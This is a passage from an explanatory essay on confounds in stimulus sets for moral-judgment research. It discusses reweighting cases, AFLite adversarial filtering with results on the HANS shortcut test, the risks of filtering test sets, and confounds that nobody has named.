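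*Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025), by Simonsohn, Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis, proposes Mix-and-Match, a more systematic way to choose stimuli. Researchers divide the possible stimuli into groups and sample from each by a procedure that others can repeat. The paper argues that the usual unsystematic selection makes confounds likely and that averaging over the stimuli then hides them. With a documented procedure, critics can at least see which kinds of story could not have been included.

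### Weighting the cases that exist

Researchers who can't collect new verdicts can reweight the old ones, as Awad and colleagues did for the Moral Machine's crossing signals. In the set of 100, giving each of the four rare vignettes a weight of 12.5 and each of the other 96 a weight of about 0.52 makes each of the four types count for a quarter. The second-person rule's weighted accuracy then falls to 50%, the same as in a crossed set.

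But four vignettes now carry half of the total weight. If an odd detail raises "wrong" verdicts by 40 points in one of the rare means cases, the estimated effect of harm as a means rises by 10 points. Without weights, it would rise by 0.8.

Weighting also can't supply combinations of features that nobody judged. If all 50 means cases had used the second person and none of the others had, there would be no cases with only one of the two features to weight more heavily. A regression could still return an estimate for each feature, but the estimates would come from the model's assumptions or its penalty on large coefficients.

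### Removing what a weak model can predict

Filtering instead removes cases that are too easy. Le Bras and colleagues studied AFLite, a method that represents each case as an embedding and repeatedly splits the data at random. For each split, it trains simple classifiers on one part and uses them to predict the labels in the other. A case's predictability score is the share of its predicted labels that were correct. AFLite removes the most predictable cases and repeats the process until too few cases exceed a threshold score or the set reaches a minimum size.

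They applied it to 550,000 pairs of sentences, each labeled by whether the second follows from the first, and kept 182,000. They then trained the same language model on all the data, on the filtered third and on a random third. The table shows each version's accuracy on HANS, a test built to catch models that use shortcuts. In all of these test cases, the second sentence does not follow from the first.

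| Shortcut | All data | Random third | Filtered third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share words | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| The second is a run of words from the first | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| The second is a grammatical unit of the first | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

These are substantial gains from a third of the data, although the last result varied widely between training runs. On other tests, the differences were mostly small, and the model trained on the random third sometimes did better. On questions that required world knowledge, for example, it scored 56.4%, compared with 53.9% for the model trained on the filtered third.

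Filtering is riskier for test sets. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered the test data for four language tasks with 18 models. The first round usually removed more than half of the cases. On one task, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with a strong model. The ranking of the models also depended on which model did the filtering.

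The filter kept a disproportionate share of cases on which the human annotators had disagreed. This is a particular problem for moral verdicts, because a small change of wording can reverse the majority in cases that divide people, and people are most likely to contradict themselves on those cases. A filtered moral set could therefore be more sensitive to wording and other features of presentation than the original.

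Filtering the 100 vignettes could also replace the confound with its reverse. Removing every case where the second-person rule predicts the majority verdict would leave only four, and the reverse rule, that third-person cases are "wrong" and second-person cases aren't, would fit all of them. AFLite should avoid this because it retrains after each round, and the pronoun stops predicting the verdict once as many cases break the rule as follow it. But that would leave only about eight vignettes, and most of the 92 discarded ones were sound.

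A filter also can't distinguish a shortcut from a good reason. If someone judges cases by whether harm is used as a means, a classifier that detects this feature can predict their judgments, and it will mark their clearest cases for removal. Giving the filter only surface features reduces this risk, but then it can remove only the confounds that somebody has listed.

### Confounds that nobody has coded

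Le Bras and colleagues developed their account of AFLite partly to escape this limit. They point out that methods based on researchers' intuitions can address only the biases that someone recognizes and lists. AFLite can remove patterns nobody has named, provided that its embeddings represent them. But it doesn't identify those patterns, so someone still has to work out whether they reflect a quirk of grammar or a moral principle.

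Other checks can signal a possible confound without identifying it. A stimulus plot may show two strange vignettes, or a principle may fail on another author's set, but a person or a language model still has to suggest what differs. The sparse autoencoder that Movva and colleagues used could propose candidates, though it might merge two features that nearly always occur together.

Some confounds wouldn't produce any warning. If every case of harm as a means, in every available set, took place on a bridge, and no other case did, "harm as a means is wrong" and "harm on bridges is wrong" would give the same answer to every vignette, whatever the sample size, order or weighting. It would be impossible to distinguish the two principles using these sets until someone thought of bridges and wrote a case of harm as a means that took place somewhere else.
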